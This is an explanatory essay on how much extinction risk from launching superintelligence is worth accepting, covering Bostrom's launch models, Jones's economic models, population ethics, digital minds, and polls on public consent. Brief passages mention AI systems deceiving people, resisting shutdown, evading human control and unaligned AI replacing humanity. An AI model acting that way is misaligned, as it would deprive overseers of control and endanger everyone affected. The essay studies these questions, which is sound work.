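People with hard lives also have more to gain and less to lose. Bostrom argues that the old, sick, poor and miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Many ethical theories give extra weight to helping the worst off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. He thinks governments that did the same would choose an earlier date than the average person's interests suggest. Bostrom also points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

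Some people think everyone deserves about 70 years and that living much longer adds little. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", the best launch date would be much later, because the young could lose most of a normal life while the old would gain little. He rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, though it doesn't show how much anyone would value living past 800.

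The argument about poverty has a larger gap, because Bostrom's models assume that everyone who survives the launch gets the long life. Commenters on LessWrong, where he posted the paper, asked why he assumed this. A poor person might instead have only a 10% chance of getting the new treatments, and otherwise live 40 more years. If the treatments give 1,400 years, the limit in the now-or-never model then falls from 97% to 77%, which hardly matters. But if they give 60 years, it falls from 33% to about 5%.

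Poor people therefore have a strong reason to hurry only if they can expect a share of the benefits or if the benefits are enormous. If they would get nothing, any risk of extinction is a pure loss to them. HIV drugs took twenty years to reach half of those infected, so poor people would have good reason to ask how soon any cures from superintelligence would reach them.

Disagreements about the best date could also delay a launch repeatedly. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group might prefer to wait another few decades. His formula wouldn't cause these delays, since it sets a level of risk rather than a date, but people don't always follow a rule when the time comes to apply it.

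### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

The economist Charles Jones approached the problem from economic growth rather than medicine. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop using AI at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. Jones asks how long society should keep using it.

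He assumes that people initially value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of losing everything, so it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon people reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer.

| What each doubling of consumption adds to wellbeing | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
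|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the previous doubling | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Economists commonly use assumptions across this whole range. Changing a seemingly technical assumption about the value of money can therefore change the acceptable chance of extinction from one in three to one in fifty.

With the same starting values, if each doubling of consumption adds half as much to wellbeing as the last, infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better than it is now. Nobody should then accept more than a 14% risk of death to get it. If each doubling adds a quarter as much as the last, the limit is about 8%.

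Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra wealth, because they give people more time to enjoy the wealth they already have. When Jones assumes that AI reduces death rates as well as raising consumption, the risk that society should accept rises greatly. His model and Bostrom's both imply that cures and longer lives could justify a much larger risk than wealth could. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring great wealth but only ordinary medical progress should tolerate far less risk than Bostrom's main examples suggest.

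In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones notes that American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of national output every year to reduce AI risk could be justified even without counting future generations.

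Spending more on safety work is more useful advice than a launch date. In Bostrom's model, faster safety progress lets people launch both sooner and at lower risk. If the risk starts at 50%, raising the rate of safety progress (k) from 0.1 to 0.5 halves the wait and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 5%. The old and the young could both support the extra spending, provided that it did speed up safety work.

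### What the models leave out

One LessWrong commenter responded to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also mean the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. The commenter imagined a deal that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the deal would be worth taking under the simplest model, but almost everyone would call it monstrous.

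Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He had added the later models because the simplest one left out so much. He also saw a moral difference between deliberately killing people chosen by lottery and allowing a risky technology to go ahead, and noted that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

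His reply deals well with the 97% figure, but in the later models it is still often optimal to launch at a risk of around 20%. A fifth of humanity is 1.6 billion people. If killing that many to benefit the rest would be an atrocity, the people launching superintelligence need more than a rise in average lifespan to justify a 20% risk to everyone.

Another objection is that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers who named gradual disempowerment, wrote on LessWrong that people also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that the effects of concern for relatives could roughly cancel out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while young people might accept more risk for the sake of their parents and grandparents.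 He added that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now.

The point about relatives is too simple, because many grandparents would refuse extra years if getting them put a grandchild in danger, and many young people who love their grandparents would not expect them to agree to that risk. If so, counting family feeling would make the best date later. Bostrom accepts that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he has not yet published.

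Häggström is most troubled that the paper has nothing about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and he thinks anyone launching superintelligence should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's people. Kulveit similarly complained that the analysis lets a planner decide on the patient's behalf. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that working out the consequences of a choice can help people make it, whoever ought to have the final decision. That is reasonable, but eight billion people with different needs can't each make their own decision about a single launch, and the models don't specify who should choose for the others.

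Häggström also worries that politicians and AI executives will treat the paper as permission to rush. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and forget the qualifications, Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

Commenters also questioned whether superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. Some proposed medical research on ageing. Others proposed cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a good reason to launch later, but noted that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

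In his models, such progress could justify a much longer pause. If death rates fell to the post-launch level as soon as AGI became possible, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 in one example with a 50% starting risk, and from 6.3 years to 18 in another with an 80% risk. With a lower discount rate, the best pause in the 80% case would be nearly 34 years. Even before the treatments existed, if people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would be no worse for them than waiting less than ten years is now. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, although a middle-aged person deciding how long to wait would need to know.

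Finally, in the models, immediate death is the worst possible outcome. Several commenters feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might use it to enslave or torment everyone else. Medicine that could keep people alive for 1,400 years could also keep them in misery for that long. Anyone who thinks there is a real chance of this can't assume that a longer life makes the gamble better, because it also makes the worst outcome worse.

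## Does the answer change if future generations count?

Bostrom's 2026 models count only people alive today. He reached a far more cautious conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which takes the impersonal view that the welfare of all possible future people matters, including people who will exist only if we make certain choices.

### Why a small risk outweighs a long delay

The essay's opening argument seems to favor haste. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If people settled it and each star supported 10^10 of them, 10^23 people could live there at once. Each century of delay would therefore mean about 10^23 fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer for every second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

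Extinction would be far worse than any realistic delay. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years, all of them equally good. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years of delay. Bostrom puts the figure at over 10 million years because galaxies last for billions. By the same arithmetic, a 50-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one part in 20 million. He concludes that utilitarians, who want as much total welfare as possible, should simply minimize existential risk.

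He thinks this argument could still hold if later years were discounted somewhat, but it would fail at a constant rate of even 1% a year. A year's delay would then lose about 1% of the future's value, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about one year instead of 10 million. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting.

The argument also requires humanity to become very safe at some point. *Summary* (Harris, 2023) outlines a challenge to it by the philosopher David Thorstad. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing all the risk from this century would add only one more. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add about five years. The huge figures hold only if the present "time of perils" ends and the risk then stays close to zero, and Thorstad finds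 little evidence for this. An aligned superintelligence might bring such safety, but the risks of building one are themselves in dispute.

How much humanity would lose by delaying progress also depends on how it ends. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines all progress happening a year sooner. If humanity lasts until the stars burn out, it loses a year at today's standard of living and gains a year at the highest standard it ever reaches. If one of its own inventions destroys it, that invention also arrives a year sooner, so humanity loses a year and gains none. Ord doesn't try to settle which ending is more likely.

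### Can a choice be wrong if it harms nobody?

Many people find the impersonal view strange, because never being born doesn't harm anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who thought morality favours "making people happy" but is neutral about "making happy people". On this person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, and the trillions who never come to exist add nothing to the loss. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that someone with this view would have to balance safety against speed, since people now alive will benefit only if they live long enough.

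The best-known difficulty for the person-affecting view is Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. If a couple conceived a split second later, they would probably have a different child. Parfit imagined a community that can either use up its natural resources or conserve them. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But the two policies lead people to meet and have children at different times, so hardly anyone born in the distant future under one policy would have existed under the other. If people born after the resources are depleted still have lives worth living, using up the resources hasn't made them worse off, and the person-affecting view implies that the policy isn't wrong.

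The way superintelligence is launched would also affect who is born. Suppose a hurried launch gives everyone alive today a long, rich life but leaves people born after 2100 poor and powerless, with lives only just worth living. A careful launch would have led to different people, who would have lived well. A strict person-affecting view has no objection to the hurried launch, which is very hard to accept.

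Adding up everyone's welfare avoids this problem but leads to another, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with 100 units of welfare each have a trillion units in total. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each, have two trillion, so the second world counts as better. Superintelligence makes the example less far-fetched, because a society that could create minds easily could build that world. Some philosophers accept the conclusion, partly because almost every credible theory seems to imply some version of it.

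*Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (Parfit, 2017) proposes a view in between, which gives weight both to the total of all benefits and to how much each person receives. On this view, a large number of good future lives matters a great deal, but tiny benefits spread over a vast population less easily outweigh large ones.

Suppose that launching superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that waiting ten years would cut this to 8%. Suppose also that 600 million people whom a successful launch would have saved would die during the wait. These numbers are invented for illustration.

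| | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives the launch | 90% | 92% |
| People alive today who can expect to get the new medicine | 7.2 billion | 6.8 billion |

Launching now is better if only people alive today count, but waiting is better if all possible people count equally. Waiting loses about 400 million long lives and raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so waiting is better if all future generations together matter at least as much as about 20 billion people alive today. If 100 million people were born every year for a million years, there would be 100 trillion of them, and each would need to count only one five-thousandth as much as a living person. Most intermediate views would therefore favour waiting. But if each year's births counted 1% less than the previous year's, all future generations together would count as much as only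 10 billion living people, and launching now would be better.

The example counts only the danger from the launch. If nuclear war and engineered diseases carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk and cancels half of the gain. On the impersonal view, the best choice is whatever makes humanity most likely to survive, which isn't always delay.

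### Can faster growth make humanity safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster growth could shorten the "time of perils", and conclude that even people who care only about humanity's survival should usually welcome faster technological progress. In their first model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on which technologies exist, so the total risk depends on how long humanity spends at each stage of technology. Nuclear weapons, for example, are dangerous for as long as countries have them.

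Stopping technological progress would not make people safe in this model. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the argument fails if the risk peaks high enough. But if humanity is bound to cross the peak, a higher peak is a stronger reason to cross it quickly. The commenter has a point, though, if people can choose when to cross. Waiting a century at 0.1% a year exposes humanity to a total risk of roughly 10%, but the wait is worthwhile if people use it to cut the risk of crossing from 30% to 20%.

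Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the danger might eventually fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more of their income on safety. The yearly risk rises with new technology, then falls as safety spending catches up. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

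In their main model, humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if two conditions hold. Each doubling of consumption must add less to wellbeing than the doubling before it, or people will never spend enough on safety. Safety spending must also be effective enough that the risk would fall if a society put all its growth into safety.

In their worked example, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and starts to fall around 2050, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance to 65.7%. They chose these numbers for illustration, but a gain this small is easily outweighed. If AI provided the ten-year jump but carried its own extinction risk above about 1.1%, humanity would be less likely to survive than without the jump. Experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%. But if superintelligence ended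 the dangerous period, it would remove the 35% risk in the example, so launching it would improve humanity's chances as long as the launch itself carried a risk below 35%. The case for hurrying therefore depends on superintelligence making humanity permanently safe, because faster growth alone adds little to the chance of survival.

The argument changes if the danger comes from inventing a technology rather than from having it. Suppose humanity will make ten risky inventions, each with a 2% chance of destroying it. The total risk is 18% whether the inventions take ten years or a hundred. If hurrying doubles the risk of each invention, the total rises to 34%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that faster progress could raise or lower this type of risk. In their model, good policy makes it more likely that faster progress lowers the risk, because one safety measure, such as testing sewage for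 new diseases, can protect against many experiments at once. They acknowledge that the model exaggerates this effect, since every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes two risks from AI. Running a model carries a risk that builds up month by month, while training a stronger one carries a risk that depends on how much stronger it is. Slowing development lengthens exposure to the first risk and leaves the second unchanged. A pause prevents the second for as long as it lasts, but the first keeps building up because existing models are still running.

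Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also applies only when all technologies speed up together. If they don't, AI's effect on safety depends, for example, on whether it speeds up work on vaccines more than work on engineered viruses.

Their strongest results assume that governments balance safety against consumption sensibly, and several writers doubt that governments would do so with AI. In a forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries build dangerous weapons out of fear of conquest, however rich they are. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build AGI and find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but can raise or lower the risk of disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that if an AI's values become fixed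 before people notice the danger, their willingness to pay for safety will come too late.

In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still find that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against halting all technology for centuries. It doesn't support Andreessen's hostility to regulation, because growth in their model makes people safer largely by leading them to impose severe regulation on dangerous technology sooner.

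### Could an outcome be worse than extinction?

Bostrom's arithmetic compares good futures with empty ones, but some futures might be worse than empty. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay, describes what Toby Ord calls a "world in chains", where a global totalitarian regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. Past tyrannies faced foreign enemies, and their rulers eventually died. A world government with AI police and anti-ageing medicine might have no foreign enemies, and its rulers might not die of old age.

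Ord compares such a regime to extinction because both would permanently destroy humanity's potential. But the comparison is doubtful for the people living under the regime. Billions of people live under dictatorships today, and most would much rather be alive than dead. A lasting tyranny would be worse than extinction only if it made life so miserable that people would be better off not living.

Futures with suffering on a vast scale should worry people on both sides of the dispute about future generations. Many people who see no duty to create happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones, a pair of beliefs that philosophers call the asymmetry. It is hard to explain why avoiding a miserable life is a gain if a happy life that never begins is no loss, but few people would give up the belief that creating miserable lives is wrong.

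How much to worry about a terrible future depends on how suffering weighs against happiness. Suppose a launch has an 80% chance of a future worth 100, a 15% chance of extinction, worth zero, and a 5% chance of a terrible future. If the terrible future is as bad as the good one is good (−100), the launch is worth 75 on average. If it is twenty times as bad (−2,000), the average is −20, which is worse than certain extinction.

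Karl Popper wrote in 1945 that one person's pain cannot be outweighed by another's pleasure, which would justify weighting suffering even more heavily. In 1958 R. N. Smart answered that anyone who cared only about reducing suffering would have to approve of a ruler who painlessly killed everyone. Smart's reply defeats the most extreme view, but not the milder claim that an hour of the worst torture is far more bad than an hour of the greatest pleasure is good.

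Nobody has a sound estimate of how likely such futures are. Cruelty might cause them, as some of Bostrom's commenters feared, but indifference seems a more likely cause. People already kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many after lives in cramped cages and sheds, and most of those who buy the meat don't want the animals to suffer. If digital minds could suffer and were profitable, a similar industry could grow much larger.

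An AI that perfectly obeyed its owner could produce a future like this without killing everyone, so avoiding extinction isn't enough. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) recommends working to improve the futures in which humanity survives, as well as to make survival more likely. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but, if it does, will achieve only a tenth of what it could. Removing all risk of extinction would raise the expected value of the future by 25%, while doubling what the survivors achieve would raise it by 100%.

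### Would digital minds count among "most people"?

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, thinks there could be hundreds of millions of AI systems that seem to have minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the true numbers could be several orders of magnitude higher or lower. Shiller counts systems that show enough of five traits, including consistent goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they feel anything. Most would probably be virtual friends, personal assistants and game characters. In less likely scenarios with far higher numbers, most would be AI office workers or inhabitants of simulations.

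Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such systems could be conscious. John Searle argued that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so a simulated mind need not feel anything. David Chalmers imagined replacing a person's brain cells one by one with chips that did exactly the same job. The person would behave as before, and Chalmers found it implausible that their experience would fade without their noticing. His argument gives good reason to think that a faithful copy of a brain would be conscious, but much less reason to think that a language model would be, since it has a different structure and has learned from human writing how to talk about feelings.

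Digital minds are hard to count, even if they are conscious. One model might act as a virtual friend to a hundred people, and it is unclear whether that makes one mind or a hundred. If every copy had a vote, the owner of a data centre could win an election by making more copies. It would be reasonable to protect digital minds from cruelty long before anyone agreed on how to give them political rights.

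If "most people" means most of those alive when the singularity comes, it excludes digital minds created afterwards. It is also hard to say whether the singularity could make those minds worse off, because most of them would never exist without superintelligence, so the non-identity problem applies to them too. A digital worker with a dull but bearable life would be no worse off than if nobody had built superintelligence, and only one whose life was not worth living could clearly be worse off. Yet if 8 billion people flourished while 20 billion digital minds suffered, it would be perverse to call the singularity a success because most humans had gained.

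AI systems might also replace humanity. If they killed everyone, they might then fill the universe with artificial minds, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone could leave it empty. Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that someone who cares only about total happiness has no obvious reason to support alignment research, because unaligned AI systems might build a future as happy as the one humans would build. People who want the human species to survive, or who care most about those alive today, can reach other conclusions. Barnett concedes that his argument is much weaker if alignment makes future minds more likely to be conscious.

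Uncertainty about these successors does little to weaken Bostrom's case for caution. If their future had half the expected value of a human one, it would still be worth waiting up to 5 million years to reduce the extinction risk from AI by one percentage point. Barnett's conclusion holds only if the AI future is, on average, better than the human one or almost exactly as good. There is some reason to expect the human future to be better, because people are certainly conscious and often care whether others suffer, while their successors might feel nothing. This advantage could be small if people spent most of their wealth on themselves and treated digital minds as they treat farm animals. But the singularity would still be a loss for the people whom the successors killed, however happy the successors were.

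## What do most people want, and does development need their consent?

Häggström wants the world's people to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, but nobody has asked them. Pollsters have asked Americans many related questions, though, and most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under binding safety rules. The share who want to stop it altogether depends heavily on the question's wording.

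### What Americans think about speed and danger

From September 24 to 28, 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought the pace too fast, a view held by 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% thought it about right and 8% too slow.

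In February 2026 the Pew Research Center had asked a similar question but also offered "not sure" as an answer. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63% answered "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". The share who think AI is moving too fast is almost the same in both polls. Support for the present pace or a faster one is much lower in Pew's, perhaps because some people with no firm opinion pick "about right" when "not sure" isn't offered.

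People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about superintelligence, jobs or a nearby data centre. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern about human survival specifically. In September, 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten it. Even a person who put the risk at 1% could reasonably choose "somewhat concerned". When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

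Fear of extinction has also become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share has since risen to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives.

### How many would support a ban?

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026, and made them choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). One policy was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban depended on the alternative offered, so both its supporters and its opponents could truthfully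 cite a figure that favors their side.

The group had found the same pattern earlier in the year in competitive House districts and Senate states. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that 62% of voters in the House districts and 60% in the Senate states preferred a ban to no regulation, but that voters strongly preferred guardrails to either. Transformer advises some scepticism, as with any advocacy poll. But the samples were large, with 2,830 and 3,969 likely voters according to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*.

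Other pollsters have asked about stopping AI in different ways. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, Verasight asked 1,509 American adults in July and August 2025 whether they supported a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". That autumn, the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe.

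| Poll | What people could choose | Share who would stop, at least for now |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, summer 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause | 67% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Answers ranging from "never" to "as quickly as possible" | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options, one of them to slow down | 30% |
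| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |

These polls describe the technology differently, so wording doesn't explain the whole range of results. But support for stopping is lowest where people could choose a milder form of caution. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% would stop development until somebody can evaluate the systems' safety, and another 47% would slow it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports another September poll, also concludes that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it.

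The way a pollster introduces a question also affects the answers. Verasight began by telling people that "some experts" had proposed a pause, and gave no argument against it. In an earlier poll, in January 2024, the firm had presented a case for each side. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 47% in that poll favoured slowing down, 24% favoured speeding up and 29% took neither side. Opinion may also have changed in the eighteen months between the two surveys.

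People also tend to agree with a proposal that sounds sensible when they aren't offered an alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This proposal is close to the ban that only 21% chose over mandatory standards. The two answers are compatible, because those standards included preventing AI from evading human control, and voters may have thought they could have that protection without a ban. Bryson Gillette's respondents rated each policy separately, and some supported policies that contradict each other. Among people who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development.

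Support for compulsory safety rules is the finding that holds through all these changes. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% against. Gallup found that 80% would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this meant slower progress. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, so campaigners for a pause can't have produced this result. In February 2026 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which briefs people on a policy before asking about it, surveyed 2,509 adults. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), its report, found that 77% favoured an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI.

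### What does the rest of the world think?

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, and people elsewhere often feel differently about AI. In a 2026 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. In the 2024 survey, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States.

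People in poorer countries might be more hopeful because they have more to gain, or because their incomes have recently risen fast alongside new technology. The surveys may also exaggerate the difference. Ipsos questions people online, and in many developing countries its respondents are richer, more urban and better educated than the general population. The 2024 survey included only one African country, South Africa.

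People who like AI products don't necessarily accept a risk of extinction, either. A shopkeeper in Jakarta may like a translation app and have no view on whether a Californian company should build superintelligence. Opinion on that question is close to unknown in most of Africa and South Asia, so anyone who claims that humanity has refused superintelligence, or that the developing world is demanding it, is guessing what billions of people think.

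### Can people be wronged by a gamble that pays off?

The Future of Life Institute released its poll together with the Superintelligence Statement, which proposes a ban that would be lifted only with strong public support. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". His complaint is partly about danger, but it would still apply if everything went well.

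Suppose a neighbour secretly bets your house while you are asleep inside. You have a 95% chance of waking up in a better house and a 5% chance of dying when yours burns down. If you wake up in the better house, you have gained, but most people would say the neighbour still wronged you, because the risk was yours to accept or refuse. On this view, a company that takes a 5% risk of killing everyone wrongs eight billion people, even if it cures their diseases.

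If every risk needed the consent of everyone exposed to it, nobody could drive a car, so philosophers have looked for a rule that permits driving but not the neighbour's bet. In 1974 Robert Nozick considered allowing some risky activities on condition that those responsible compensate their victims. Much of accident law works this way. But compensation is impossible after extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

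The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different test, under which people may expose someone to a risk only if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly passes, because most people on the road both create the danger and benefit from the transport. Superintelligence would pass for someone who could expect a good share of the cures and wealth, provided the risk were small enough, but would fail for a poor farmer who bore the same risk of death as an AI company's shareholders and could expect almost nothing in return.

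The size of the risk matters as well. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so they would take nearly 70 years to kill that many.

Some people would object to superintelligence even if it were certain to obey its makers. It would carry out its makers' values, which billions of others might not share. Many people think work gives life its meaning, and some believe on religious grounds that humans should not abolish death. Governments would also have reason to object, because a rival's obedient superintelligence might look like the start of a conquest.

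This second complaint depends on how AI develops. If one company or country leaps far ahead, everyone else would have to live with its choices, and its actions could fairly be called "aggression". If many developers sell systems of similar ability, customers can choose among them, and the result looks more like industrialisation, which also overturned ways of life that people valued. Even then, people who refused to use the systems would be only slightly protected, because they would still live in an economy that ran on AI.

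### Technologies that nobody voted on

Supporters of acceleration can reply that humanity never voted on the steam engine, electricity or the internet. Each harmed some people who had not agreed to it, as steam-powered looms harmed handloom weavers, and requiring their consent might have kept the world poor. Requiring unanimous consent would be even worse, because one person could block a cure for everyone else.

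This reply defeats a demand for unanimity, but societies do require permission for some technologies. A company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on its first nuclear power station, which was already complete. Just over half of the voters said no, and the plant never opened. Early steam engines needed no such permission, partly because a boiler explosion killed only the people nearby, and engineers could learn from it to build better boilers. If superintelligence killed everyone, nobody could learn from the mistake, so the lack of permission for earlier inventions gives its builders little right to go ahead without it.

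Americans' choice of government is also weak evidence that they consent to AI development. President Trump opposes slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage, but an election decides hundreds of issues at once, and in the AP-NORC poll 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. American voters can't consent on behalf of people in Nigeria either.

### Who consented to a delay?

A delay would also lead to deaths, perhaps 30 million for each year of delay, among people who never agreed to wait. Whatever a government chooses, it will be deciding for some people who would have chosen differently.

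Many moral traditions distinguish between killing people and failing to save them. An ambulance driver may put others at slight risk by running a red light to get a patient to hospital, but may not drive through a crowd. If that is right, the needs of the sick can justify a small risk to everyone else but not a large one.

The distinction supports a ban less than it seems to, because a government that enforces a ban actively stops willing researchers from helping willing patients. That objection to interference is why people with fatal illnesses can sometimes get experimental drugs. But those patients risk only their own lives, whereas a failed superintelligence would also kill people who never asked for the treatment.

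### Did the people polled weigh the benefits?

Several pollsters mentioned a downside of waiting, which helps answer an objection Andreessen or Barnett might raise, that the polls measure fear because respondents never thought about what they would lose. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if this delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted faster development even if it led to mistakes.

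Bryson Gillette asked people to judge the benefits one by one. 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 67% thought the same about solving the major problems of science. Yet 64% wanted nobody to build it at all, or at least not until it was safe. So most respondents were not simply ignoring the benefits.

These questions still leave out numbers that a person would need to make an informed decision: how long the delay would last, how many people might die during it and how much it might reduce the risk. Someone willing to wait two years might refuse to wait forty. The questions also don't specify what counts as a "breakthrough", which could mean a better phone or a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

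Older people's answers also suggest that respondents were not making the calculation in Bostrom's models, where the old have the most reason to hurry. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Perhaps older voters don't expect the cures to arrive in time, or are thinking about their grandchildren.

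It's unclear whether better-informed people would be more willing to go ahead with superhuman AI. When Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can do, 79% of those with high scores considered possible extinction a good reason not to build it, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But the test covered whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so the scores partly measured whether people had heard about the dangers. People who called themselves experts or often used AI were more open to letting technology companies take part in the decision.

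### What would each side need to show?

People who say development needs consent would have to specify whose consent and how to obtain it. A majority of Americans is too few, and a vote of all humanity is impractical. Agreement among governments that represent most of the world's people would be a workable substitute, although many of those governments are dictatorships. Bryson Gillette's respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations and national regulators to decide, which suggests people would accept a decision by institutions they trust. Supporters of a permanent ban would also need evidence that people want one, but even in the poll that campaigners commissioned, only 30% did.

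Developers who want to build superintelligence without asking the public could try to show that the risk is tiny. Manhattan Project physicists did something similar before they tested the bomb in July 1945, also without asking the public. They calculated that a nuclear explosion could not set fire to the atmosphere. No AI company can offer a comparable calculation, and the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is far from tiny.

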